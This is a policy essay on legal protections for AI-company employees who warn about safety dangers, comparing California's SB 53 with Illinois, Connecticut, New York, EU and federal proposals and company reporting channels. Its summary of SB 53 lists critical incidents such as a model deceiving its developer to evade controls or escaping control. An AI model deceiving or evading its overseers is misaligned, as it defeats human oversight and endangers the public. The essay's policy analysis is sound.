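The False Claims Act lawsuits also describe what companies did with internal warnings. Of the employees who sued, 897 had first raised the problem at work, usually with a direct supervisor or top management. Almost none had used a hotline. Companies did not respond to about 60% of the allegations, responded to another 10% with an attempted cover-up, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. They fired 37% of these employees and harassed 16%. Only about a fifth reported no retaliation.

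These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and companies that handled a warning well would not be in the sample. An employee therefore can't use the figures to judge how her manager will probably react. They are better evidence about why people go to the government, because most of these employees had first gone to their managers without success.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's 2019 version of *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* adds that employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate. If so, employees judged their employers fairly accurately. A company that wants to hear about problems first would gain more by investigating them than by objecting to whistleblower rewards.

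In the published study, Dey and colleagues followed employees for up to ten years after they sued, comparing each with a colleague of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The estimate uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so it would miss someone who earned much less but did not move. Among 89 employees whose careers the researchers could trace online, the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years, and for just over half, that job was at least as good as the old one. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep an online career profile up to date.

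Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied the share of lawsuits that settled (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and by the whistleblower's usual share (20%). That would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. But most whistleblowers received no reward, and those who did waited four years on average for their money. Rewards therefore probably help least the employees who can least afford to be dismissed, such as those with a mortgage.

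### Whether companies behaved better

In theory, executives break fewer rules if they think employees may report them. According to an article by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the accounting researcher Heemin Lee first tested this with state false claims acts, which can apply to a company when a state pension fund owns its shares. Exposure to these laws reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and the SEC's program had a similar effect. Lee and Philip Berger later compared companies newly exposed to paid tips under Dodd-Frank with companies already exposed under state law. They also concluded that the program deterred fraud.

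Jaron Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had complained to the government of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies, the companies with complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax for at least two years. This result is closer to the researcher's situation because many of these disputes began with a warning to a manager. However, a company may improve after a public embarrassment or after replacing its finance chief, without managers becoming any more willing to listen.

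Call and colleagues linked whistleblowers with heavier penalties and longer prison sentences. They also found that regulators started proceedings sooner when an employee was involved, which leaves a manager who has ignored a warning less time to repair or conceal the problem. None of these studies observed conversations inside companies. Fraud may have fallen because managers answered employees' warnings, or because executives who feared tips never proposed the fraud to employees.

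### What an outside route does for a warning inside

The threat of a report to the regulator can give an employee leverage even if her boss does not fear prison. In the earlier example, a vice-president with no criminal exposure ignored the researcher because a delay would cost him a $100,000 bonus. Suppose a regulator that learned of her results could stop the launch, and the company would then dismiss him for hiding them, costing him $400,000. He would do better to delay if he thought the chance of her going to the regulator was more than one in four. An award makes her more likely to go, and so would any attempt to punish her. She can still take the problem to him first, since he can prevent the launch on his own.

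The calculation depends on the regulator being able to act. Companies that inflate their profits break existing rules, and the SEC can compare the published figures with the true ones. Releasing a model after one bad biology result usually breaks no federal law, and a week before launch the company may not yet have told investors anything false that the researcher could report to the SEC. An outside report could then pose almost no risk to the vice-president, which would leave the researcher with almost no leverage.

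Awards would also reach her too late. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties for a violation, so an employee who prevents a harm, leaving nothing to penalise, earns nothing. In her case the most valuable report would persuade the vice-president to postpone the launch. A reward for that would have to be a fixed sum for a finding that proved correct, and someone outside the company would have to confirm the flaw before anyone was hurt. Otherwise, the people most likely to collect would be those who reported after a disaster. The SEC discourages waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025, but this works only if there is already a violation to report.

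## Which AI employees may report what, and to whom

Releasing a model after one bad biology result is usually legal, so a law that protects only people who report rule-breaking would do little for the researcher who emails the vice-president about such a result a week before launch. California, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws that also protect some AI employees who report a danger. Whether these laws protect her depends on which employees they cover, how serious the danger must be, and who may receive the report.

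### California's two tiers

The broader of California's two protections rests on an older law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids employers to punish any employee for telling the government, or someone with authority over her, about what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 gave AI companies new rules to violate, so their employees now have more to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal research institute's analysis, gives examples such as a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework, or one that misleads the public about catastrophic risk. (A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.)

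The narrower protection is new, and only a "covered employee" has it. She can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. Under section 1107, in FindLaw's text, she is someone whose job includes assessing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. These include:

- someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and causing injury or property loss
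- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- a developer losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The danger she reports must come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

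A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

### Two emails to the same vice-president

The researcher tests models for dangerous biology, so she is a covered employee on any reading. Her results show that the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen that could plausibly injure more than 50 people in one release, and the model's outputs are evidence that her belief is reasonable. If the vice-president is in her chain of command, he has authority over her. If he isn't, she would have to argue that he is a covered employee who can correct the problem. An executive who decides whether risky models ship probably is.

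The company's best reply would be that the model's output contained nothing new. SB 53 does not count a risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, and a lawyer might find most of the steps in published papers. Her email would be safer if it explained what the model's output added to those papers.

Suppose an engineer who designs the chatbot's menus sees the same answers in a trial user's log and emails the same vice-president on the same day. She isn't responsible for assessing or managing risk, so she is probably not a covered employee. The older law is unlikely to help her either, because the company has not released the model yet and so has not broken its safety framework. If the vice-president dismisses her on Monday, she has no clear claim under either law, though she could try arguing that the dismissal violated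 public policy. If she waits until the model is public, she can report the breach with protection, so California law gives her a reason to wait.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to safety, but it could extend to anyone with some responsibility for information security, or include only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide. Before then, employees may get some indication of their employer's view, because the developer must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to each covered employee every year. If it sends individual notices, an engineer who never receives one can guess that her employer doesn't consider her covered.

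SB 53 may also cover employees without protecting all their warnings about the risks they manage. A security engineer who guards model weights is arguably a covered employee, since a theft of the weights that causes any property loss is a critical safety incident. But if he warns his manager that weak access controls make a theft likely, SB 53 protects the warning only if the theft could lead to a catastrophe or the weakness already breaks the law.

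### Disputes over the threshold and contractors

LawAI's main complaint about the threshold is that nobody can calculate whether an unfamiliar danger would hurt 51 people or 49, so an employee who is unsure may say nothing. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people in separate incidents. The cyberattack clause excludes any attack that a person directs, however large.

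One argument for the narrow scope, which LawAI accepts, is that the people responsible for critical incidents are likely to be the best judges of the risks, so their reports should be better informed. A high threshold might also keep minor complaints from flooding the attorney general's office, in line with Takáts's model. That argument is reasonable for reports to the government but weak for reports to a boss, who should want to hear about a danger to ten people.

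SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety tests. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but the California Legislature's analysis lists their removal among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. If the researcher worked for an outside testing firm, she would have no protection for sending the same email about the same test result. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

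### What happens if the company retaliates

A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but she has a retaliation claim only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. The difference matters most for early warnings. Suppose the researcher sees the dangerous answer in two attempts out of 200 and reports it honestly before checking whether it would work. She has used the channel properly, but if someone works out who she is and her manager demotes her, a court could decide that two unchecked answers were not reasonable cause.

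Someone may well work out who wrote an anonymous report. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company to look for the author, and that there are fewer possible authors if only covered employees can use the channel.

If she sues, the burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, also lets a judge order temporary relief early in the case if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. Early relief may be the most valuable part of the law for an employee who depends on her salary, because a case can last for years. Trevor Murray, the UBS strategist, was facing a new trial 13 years after his dismissal.

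The fines for retaliation are small. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the lack of proper remedies. LawAI is less critical because the employee can sue for damages, which could far exceed the fine if she has lost a large salary.

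### What officers and directors receive each quarter

Under section 1107.1, the company must give anyone who reports through the channel a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. The statute refers to the disclosures themselves, though commentators often describe this as a quarterly summary.

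For criminal exposure, the most important clause in SB 53 may be the one that requires companies to pass employees' warnings on to officers and directors. Offences that require knowledge are easiest to prove against people who received a warning. At GM, lawyers below the general counsel settled the ignition-switch cases and did not tell him about the pattern. If a covered employee had reported that pattern through a channel like California's, every officer and director should have received the report within three months. An officer who then told investors that there was no known safety problem would be at much greater risk of a fraud charge under existing law.

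The quarterly deadline is too slow for the researcher's launch, though, because a report she files a week beforehand might not reach the directors until the model has been public for nearly three months. Her first monthly update could also come too late. An email would reach the vice-president at once. The reporting channel works better for dangers that persist after release, because an officer who reads about one and leaves the model available is making a new decision with knowledge of the danger.

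Only disclosures made through the channel must go to the officers and directors. At a company where people raise problems by email or in meetings, the quarterly file might be empty, and an executive could cite it as evidence that staff had no concerns. Executives who want less on file could also put the channel under the legal department. LawAI warns that this could deter employees, since those lawyers' duty is to the company.

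SB 53 makes an exception to the company's duty to share disclosures when an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing. If the researcher reports only that the model failed a test, her report goes to every officer, but if she adds that a particular officer told her team to hide the results, the company need not send it to him. (A vice-president may not be an officer, depending on how the company is organised.) The exception protects her, but it also removes one way to prove that he had been warned. The protection is also incomplete because the clause, unlike Connecticut's version, doesn't forbid the company to tell him.

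### Naming a responsible officer

When a report reaches twenty officers and directors, each of them may expect someone else to act. One remedy is to make a particular officer responsible in advance. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency framework, a legislative proposal, would have required large developers to identify a corporate officer responsible for carrying out their safety plans. It would also have made it illegal for a developer to lie about following its plan, so that existing whistleblower laws would cover an employee who exposed the lie. SB 53 protects employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee" in the same way.

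Illinois comes closest to requiring a responsible officer. From 2028, independent auditors must assess each large developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The auditors' published findings will give employees some idea of whom to warn, which GM's staff often didn't know.

If that officer also receives the channel's disclosures, she has both the information and the authority to act on it, so she would be the obvious defendant if Congress ever extended the *Park* doctrine to AI. Other executives might be relieved to have someone to blame. But if she can't stop a release, naming her moves the criminal exposure to a person with little control over the danger, and her staff may hesitate to send her a warning that she can't act on and that might be used to convict her.

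### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

The state laws that AEI compares look similar on transparency and incident reporting but differ a good deal in their provisions on employees. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California already requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly disclosure to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists all three as ways Illinois goes beyond California.

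As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's employee section, including the definition of a covered employee and the 50-person threshold. It adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it leaves out California's clauses on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation.

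Illinois employees are better protected under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* (2024) has barred employers from retaliating against any employee who tells a supervisor, principal officer or board member about a practice that she believes in good faith poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers employees outside safety roles and some contract workers. An employee who wins can get her job back, with back pay, interest, legal costs, up to $10,000 in further damages and a $10,000 penalty paid to her. The Act would therefore protect the menu designer for sending her email if she worked in Chicago.

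SB 315 appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the section that deals with employees is Section 20. A judge would probably correct the reference, but employees deciding whether to contact the state may want certainty. In Denmark, the number of aviation incident reports halved after a freedom of information request made their contents public.

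Connecticut's law, part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), took effect on 1 October 2026, but large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The definition of catastrophic risk omits loss of control, so an employee who fears that a model will escape its developer has to show that it would also help with a weapon, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime. The law forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that lets managers retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger, so a manager who dismissed her without such a policy might not violate it. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

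Business groups thought even this was unnecessary. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, objected to adding AI rules to what it called already robust protections for employees who raise public safety concerns. It said it had worked with lawmakers to limit the new rules' scope.

The business association's argument has some force in states with a strong general law, such as New York, though not in states that protect only reports of violations. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, doesn't address whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. But section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific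 danger to public health or safety. LawAI says this covers significant harm to even one person. An employee who wants to go to a public body must usually try to tell her supervisor first, which favours upward reporting. A menu designer in New York is better off under this general law than one in California is under SB 53.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, and also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over a report. LawAI regrets that California left family members out of its whistleblower protections, because both partners in San Francisco Bay Area couples often work in AI.

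The directive protects reports of breaches of law rather than danger itself, but it also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur". The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model with a known pathogen flaw could well be a breach. An employee in Paris could therefore report the flaw a week before launch, which the menu designer in California could not safely do. The Paris employee can report to either her employer or the authorities, and the directive also protects going public in some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. The company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is slower than California's monthly updates. Each member state sets its own penalties, and the directive would not normally protect someone employed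 in San Francisco.

| Law | Must the employee work on safety to report a danger? | How serious the danger must be | Penalty for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Up to $10,000, plus her own damages |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Same as California | None listed |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | No | Substantial and specific danger | $10,000 to her, plus damages; also a misdemeanor |
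| Connecticut | Yes | Same as California, without loss of control | Up to $1,000 |
| New York Labor Law | No | Substantial and specific danger | Up to $10,000, plus damages |
| EU directive | No | A breach of the AI Act, actual or very likely | Set by each country |

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could give every AI employee in the country the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. AIWI (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that a report to a supervisor with authority to act would count. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court. The bill would cover the menu designer's email.

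S. 1792 has not advanced as a separate bill. According to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, it had six co-sponsors from both parties, but only one of them sat on the 23-member committee considering it. Under the bill, an employee would first take a complaint to OSHA, which ruled for employees in 3.6% of its early Sarbanes-Oxley decisions. She would therefore depend heavily on whether OSHA's investigators understood AI companies.

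In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors. They identify three remaining gaps:

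- The bills would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but they would not forbid it to impose one. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 penalises the agreement itself. SB 53 also forbids developers to make such contracts with covered employees, so California is ahead here.
- Unpaid outsiders who test models, such as academics, would have no protection if a company cut off their access after a bad finding.
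- The bills do not clearly treat taking back an employee's shares as retaliation. At many AI companies, shares make up much of an employee's pay, and she can often sell them only when the company allows it.

Gitau and colleagues add that the original bill does not cover employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who told her boss that the company was breaking SB 53 would still need protection under California law.

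That protection could disappear. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with its own whistleblower section. The draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the following month, kept the idea of overriding state laws but dropped the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls that section the draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign their rights away.

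According to the same commentary, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws the bill would displace. If the bill displaced SB 53's employee sections, the researcher would lose her protection as a covered employee, and no federal protection would replace it. General whistleblower laws like New York's would be more likely to survive because they aren't about AI. The bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident to the government, but it would not stop an employer from dismissing an employee for using it.

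The bill was still in committee when Kelley (2026) reported, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September session to amend it. After the Hugging Face break-in, his priority was adding language on containing models. Congress now also has the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act to consider. An employee's threat to report outside the company would carry more weight if she could report to the federal regulator they propose, rather than to California's attorney general, who cannot block a model. That assumes the final law would protect her and would not remove state protections without replacing them.

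### Making retaliation a crime

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add criminal penalties for retaliation. They make the same argument Judge Wynn made about coal mines, that a company can treat a $10,000 fine as a cost of removing a troublesome employee, but a manager can't treat a jail sentence that way.

In Illinois, violating the Whistleblower Act is already a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail. The Act's definition of an employer includes people who act for the company in dealing with its employees. A vice-president there who fired someone for warning him about a dangerous model could therefore personally risk prosecution, even though releasing the model might not be a crime. California also makes retaliation under its older whistleblower law a misdemeanor, but SB 53 put its employee sections in a separate chapter, so it's unclear whether the criminal penalty applies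 to them.

The main objection is that managers sometimes have good reasons to dismiss people who have reported something. A manager who fears prosecution might keep a careless tester on a safety team, which would be dangerous. Prosecutors would also have to prove the manager's motive beyond reasonable doubt, and managers seldom write their motives down, so convictions would probably be rare.

Criminalising retaliation would nevertheless discourage upward reporting less than criminalising a dangerous release. An executive who could go to prison over a release may be safer if he never learns about the danger. If the crime is retaliation, he is safer not knowing who reported the danger, but he can still read the whole report. An anonymous channel would protect both him and the employee, but only if he doesn't try to identify the employee. In Britain, regulators fined Jes Staley of Barclays for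 trying to identify an anonymous letter-writer, which SB 53 does not expressly prohibit.

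## How freely bad news travels inside AI companies

No AI executive has yet faced prison over safety, so if employees at these companies hold back bad news now, they do it for other reasons. To judge later how a criminal law affected their candour, researchers would need to know how candid employees were before it. The available evidence is patchy, and most of it concerns OpenAI, which may not be representative of its competitors.

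### The OpenAI exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, which he had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write that OpenAI was also pressing other departing employees to sign or lose their vested shares, on terms so broad that they ruled out criticism based on publicly known facts.

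Journalists exposed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them, and it has since dropped the requirement, according to the technology news site The Information.

The agreements restricted only what people said after leaving, but they probably also weakened warnings inside the company. A vice-president who doesn't fear prison may still listen to a researcher because she could resign and make her results public. If speaking out would cost her $2 million, he has much less reason to worry that she will.

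In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

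SB 53 has since met some of these complaints with its anonymous channel and its ban on contracts that silence covered employees. But the channel goes to the company's own staff, and no independent organisation has the role that the letter proposed. Exit terms are also still in dispute. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives Meta's reporting policy reasonable marks but calls it "undermined" by Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

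### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

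Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Her warning did reach the people who made the decision, so the case is weak evidence about whether bad news gets through at OpenAI. It may matter more for its effect on what her colleagues expect to happen to someone who objects. At GM, Steven Oakley held back because he believed, correctly or not, that his predecessor had lost the job for raising safety problems.

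Gitau and colleagues want federal law to presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show another reason. In a dispute like Beiermeister's, the company would then have to prove its account, but only if the law protected the objection.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three more employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. Koch (2026), who leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-regulation.

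An employee who discusses a safety problem with an outside researcher may think of it as ordinary science, while her employer sees a leak. The researcher in the earlier example is less likely to be seen as a leaker because she emails her own vice-president. But her colleagues may overlook the difference between reporting internally and talking to outsiders when they hear that three people who cared about safety have gone.

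Some employees were clearly not intimidated. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2 October 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They are also the people who could most easily find another job.

### Who reads a safety report

An employee's report gives her leverage over an executive only if he learns what is in it. The table shows where a safety report would go at five developers. It is based mainly on evidence from the Future of Life Institute, which covers the period up to 3 June 2026.

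| Developer | Has it published a policy? | Who receives a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The Compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee |
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a board member if the report is about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct lists channels and promises no retaliation | Not public |
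| Meta | No, and it is still writing its AI rules | Under the planned rules, the Chief AI Officer and two others |
| xAI | No | Not public; xAI says staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats |

OpenAI (2026) defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Contractors can report one too. The engineer who designs chatbot menus, whom SB 53 probably doesn't protect, could therefore report the pathogen answer under OpenAI's policy. But employees usually can't enforce a company's promise not to retaliate in court, as AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns.

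OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. People who report misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review is finished, and that review is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information. They may conclude that the company has already made the decision properly, in which case they need not take the report further.

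This is a reasonable way to treat a disagreement about uncertain evidence, but it would not help a researcher who needs an answer within a week. If the reviewers recorded that the vice-president had seen the biology results before he approved the launch, a prosecutor could later use that record as good evidence of what he knew.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both receives reports and approves decisions about releasing models, subject to the chief executive's final judgement on the risk assessment. Meta's planned rules would send reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases. If an offence required knowledge, an officer in this position could hardly claim that nobody had told them, so they would also have the strongest reason to discourage reporting.

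AIWI made 13 recommendations to OpenAI before the company revised its policy. It judged that the revision wholly or partly met eight of them, though OpenAI said it had already started rewriting. OpenAI still offers no appeal, and its policy does not commit to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though it may provide them in practice. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy leaves out other kinds of misconduct, but that Anthropic was the first of these companies to promise to monitor its own reporting system.

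Outsiders can't check how well the companies' internal reporting systems work, because none of them regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic has informally given some usage information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), all eight companies scored zero both for measuring effectiveness and for letting employees appeal. Elsewhere, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study released statistics on whistleblowing cases, and Volkswagen now does so every year.

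According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### What employees say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider said managers would automatically hear if someone took the internal whistleblowing training.

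If that last claim is true of even one company, the training could discourage the people who most need it. But AIWI gives no sample size, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are unlikely to be typical. AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at six developers. The planned report will not compare companies, so it may show how common fear is but not which reporting systems reduce it.

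AIWI also reviewed six cases with publicly named whistleblowers. All six reported internally before going outside the company, and each case led to some change there. These cases can't show how often internal reporting succeeds, because a warning that worked at once would never have become a public case.

The same problem affects Beri and Baker's (2026) dataset of whistleblowing cases, which is not limited to AI. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and only 13% had reported anonymously. The second figure does suggest that anonymous lines play a small part in the cases that become known.

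The largest public display of candour by AI employees came on 28 July 2026 with the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers wanted Washington to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

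An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers on the first day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may simply have disliked publicity. The statement shows that many AI employees will talk about danger in general, but it is much weaker evidence that they would tell a particular executive, a week before launch, that his model is unsafe.

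### What would change the effect of criminal exposure

AI developers differ from mines and car makers in several ways that matter for internal reporting. Nobody has tested how these differences would interact with a threat of prison, so the judgements below are inferences.

Many of the risks are uncertain and often not illegal, so employees may stay silent, mainly because a warning seems pointless. Bill Ross could point to coal dust and a safety standard. A researcher who thinks a model makes a poisoning somewhat more likely has no such standard to cite, and her vice-president may honestly disagree. The problem would be smaller if the law made a specific act the offence, such as releasing a model that had failed a required test. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help the researcher much. Gitau and colleagues point out that it would protect a report of danger only if the company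 had also failed to "appropriately respond", which she could hardly know when she sent her warning.

Large holdings of unvested shares also discourage reporting. In the worked example, the researcher had a one-in-five chance of losing $200,000 through retaliation, an expected cost of $40,000. If she would also lose $2 million in unvested shares, the expected cost rises to $440,000, while preventing the harm is still worth $60,000 to her. She would then report only if the chance of dismissal were below about 3%. The law on recovering unvested shares after retaliation is unsettled, so she couldn't count on getting them back in court.

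The vice-president's own shares weaken her leverage over him. If he holds $20 million of them and a delay would cut their value by 2%, he would lose $400,000 by waiting, twice the expected cost of the conviction he would risk by launching. Employees who have already sold their shares risk less money by being frank. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, writes that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff will soon be worth tens of millions or billions of dollars. Once a developer's shares are publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley could also protect employees who report that it made false statements to investors about safety.

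Of the factors discussed here, dependence on a visa most clearly favours silence. A foreign researcher whose right to stay in the United States depends on her job could lose both by reporting bad news. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill does not protect immigration status. If a criminal law covered staff as well as executives, she would have more to fear, because a conviction can lead to deportation. A law that exposed only executives would not threaten her directly, but it would give a vice-president a stronger motive to use his power over her to keep her quiet.

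Researchers who both build and assess a model would, like the Dutch controllers, have to report themselves. This gives them a reason to stay silent if the law exposes staff to prosecution, but makes little difference if it exposes only executives. The overlap between building and assessing may be growing. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its work to other groups. If those groups also build models, more people will be assessing their own work.

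Easily searched written discussion favours leverage, at least at first. Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review a company risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With a similar tool, investigators could quickly find every message that mentioned the biology tests, and a vice-president would struggle to argue that the important one was lost among hundreds. OpenAI lists using non-approved communication channels as possible misconduct, so its staff would take a risk by moving a conversation elsewhere.

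The advantage might not last. After a first prosecution, people could start saying less in writing, as GM's engineers did when they feared lawsuits. The company could also use the same tools to work out who wrote an anonymous complaint.

Rival employers who are ready to hire give a researcher more leverage, because with another offer she loses less if her boss dismisses her. They help less if her visa ties her to one company or if rivals avoid people known for causing trouble. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43% to 57% of Beri and Baker's cases. But a good offer also makes it easier for her to leave without warning anyone, and the vice-president would then launch without hearing about the pathogen result from her.
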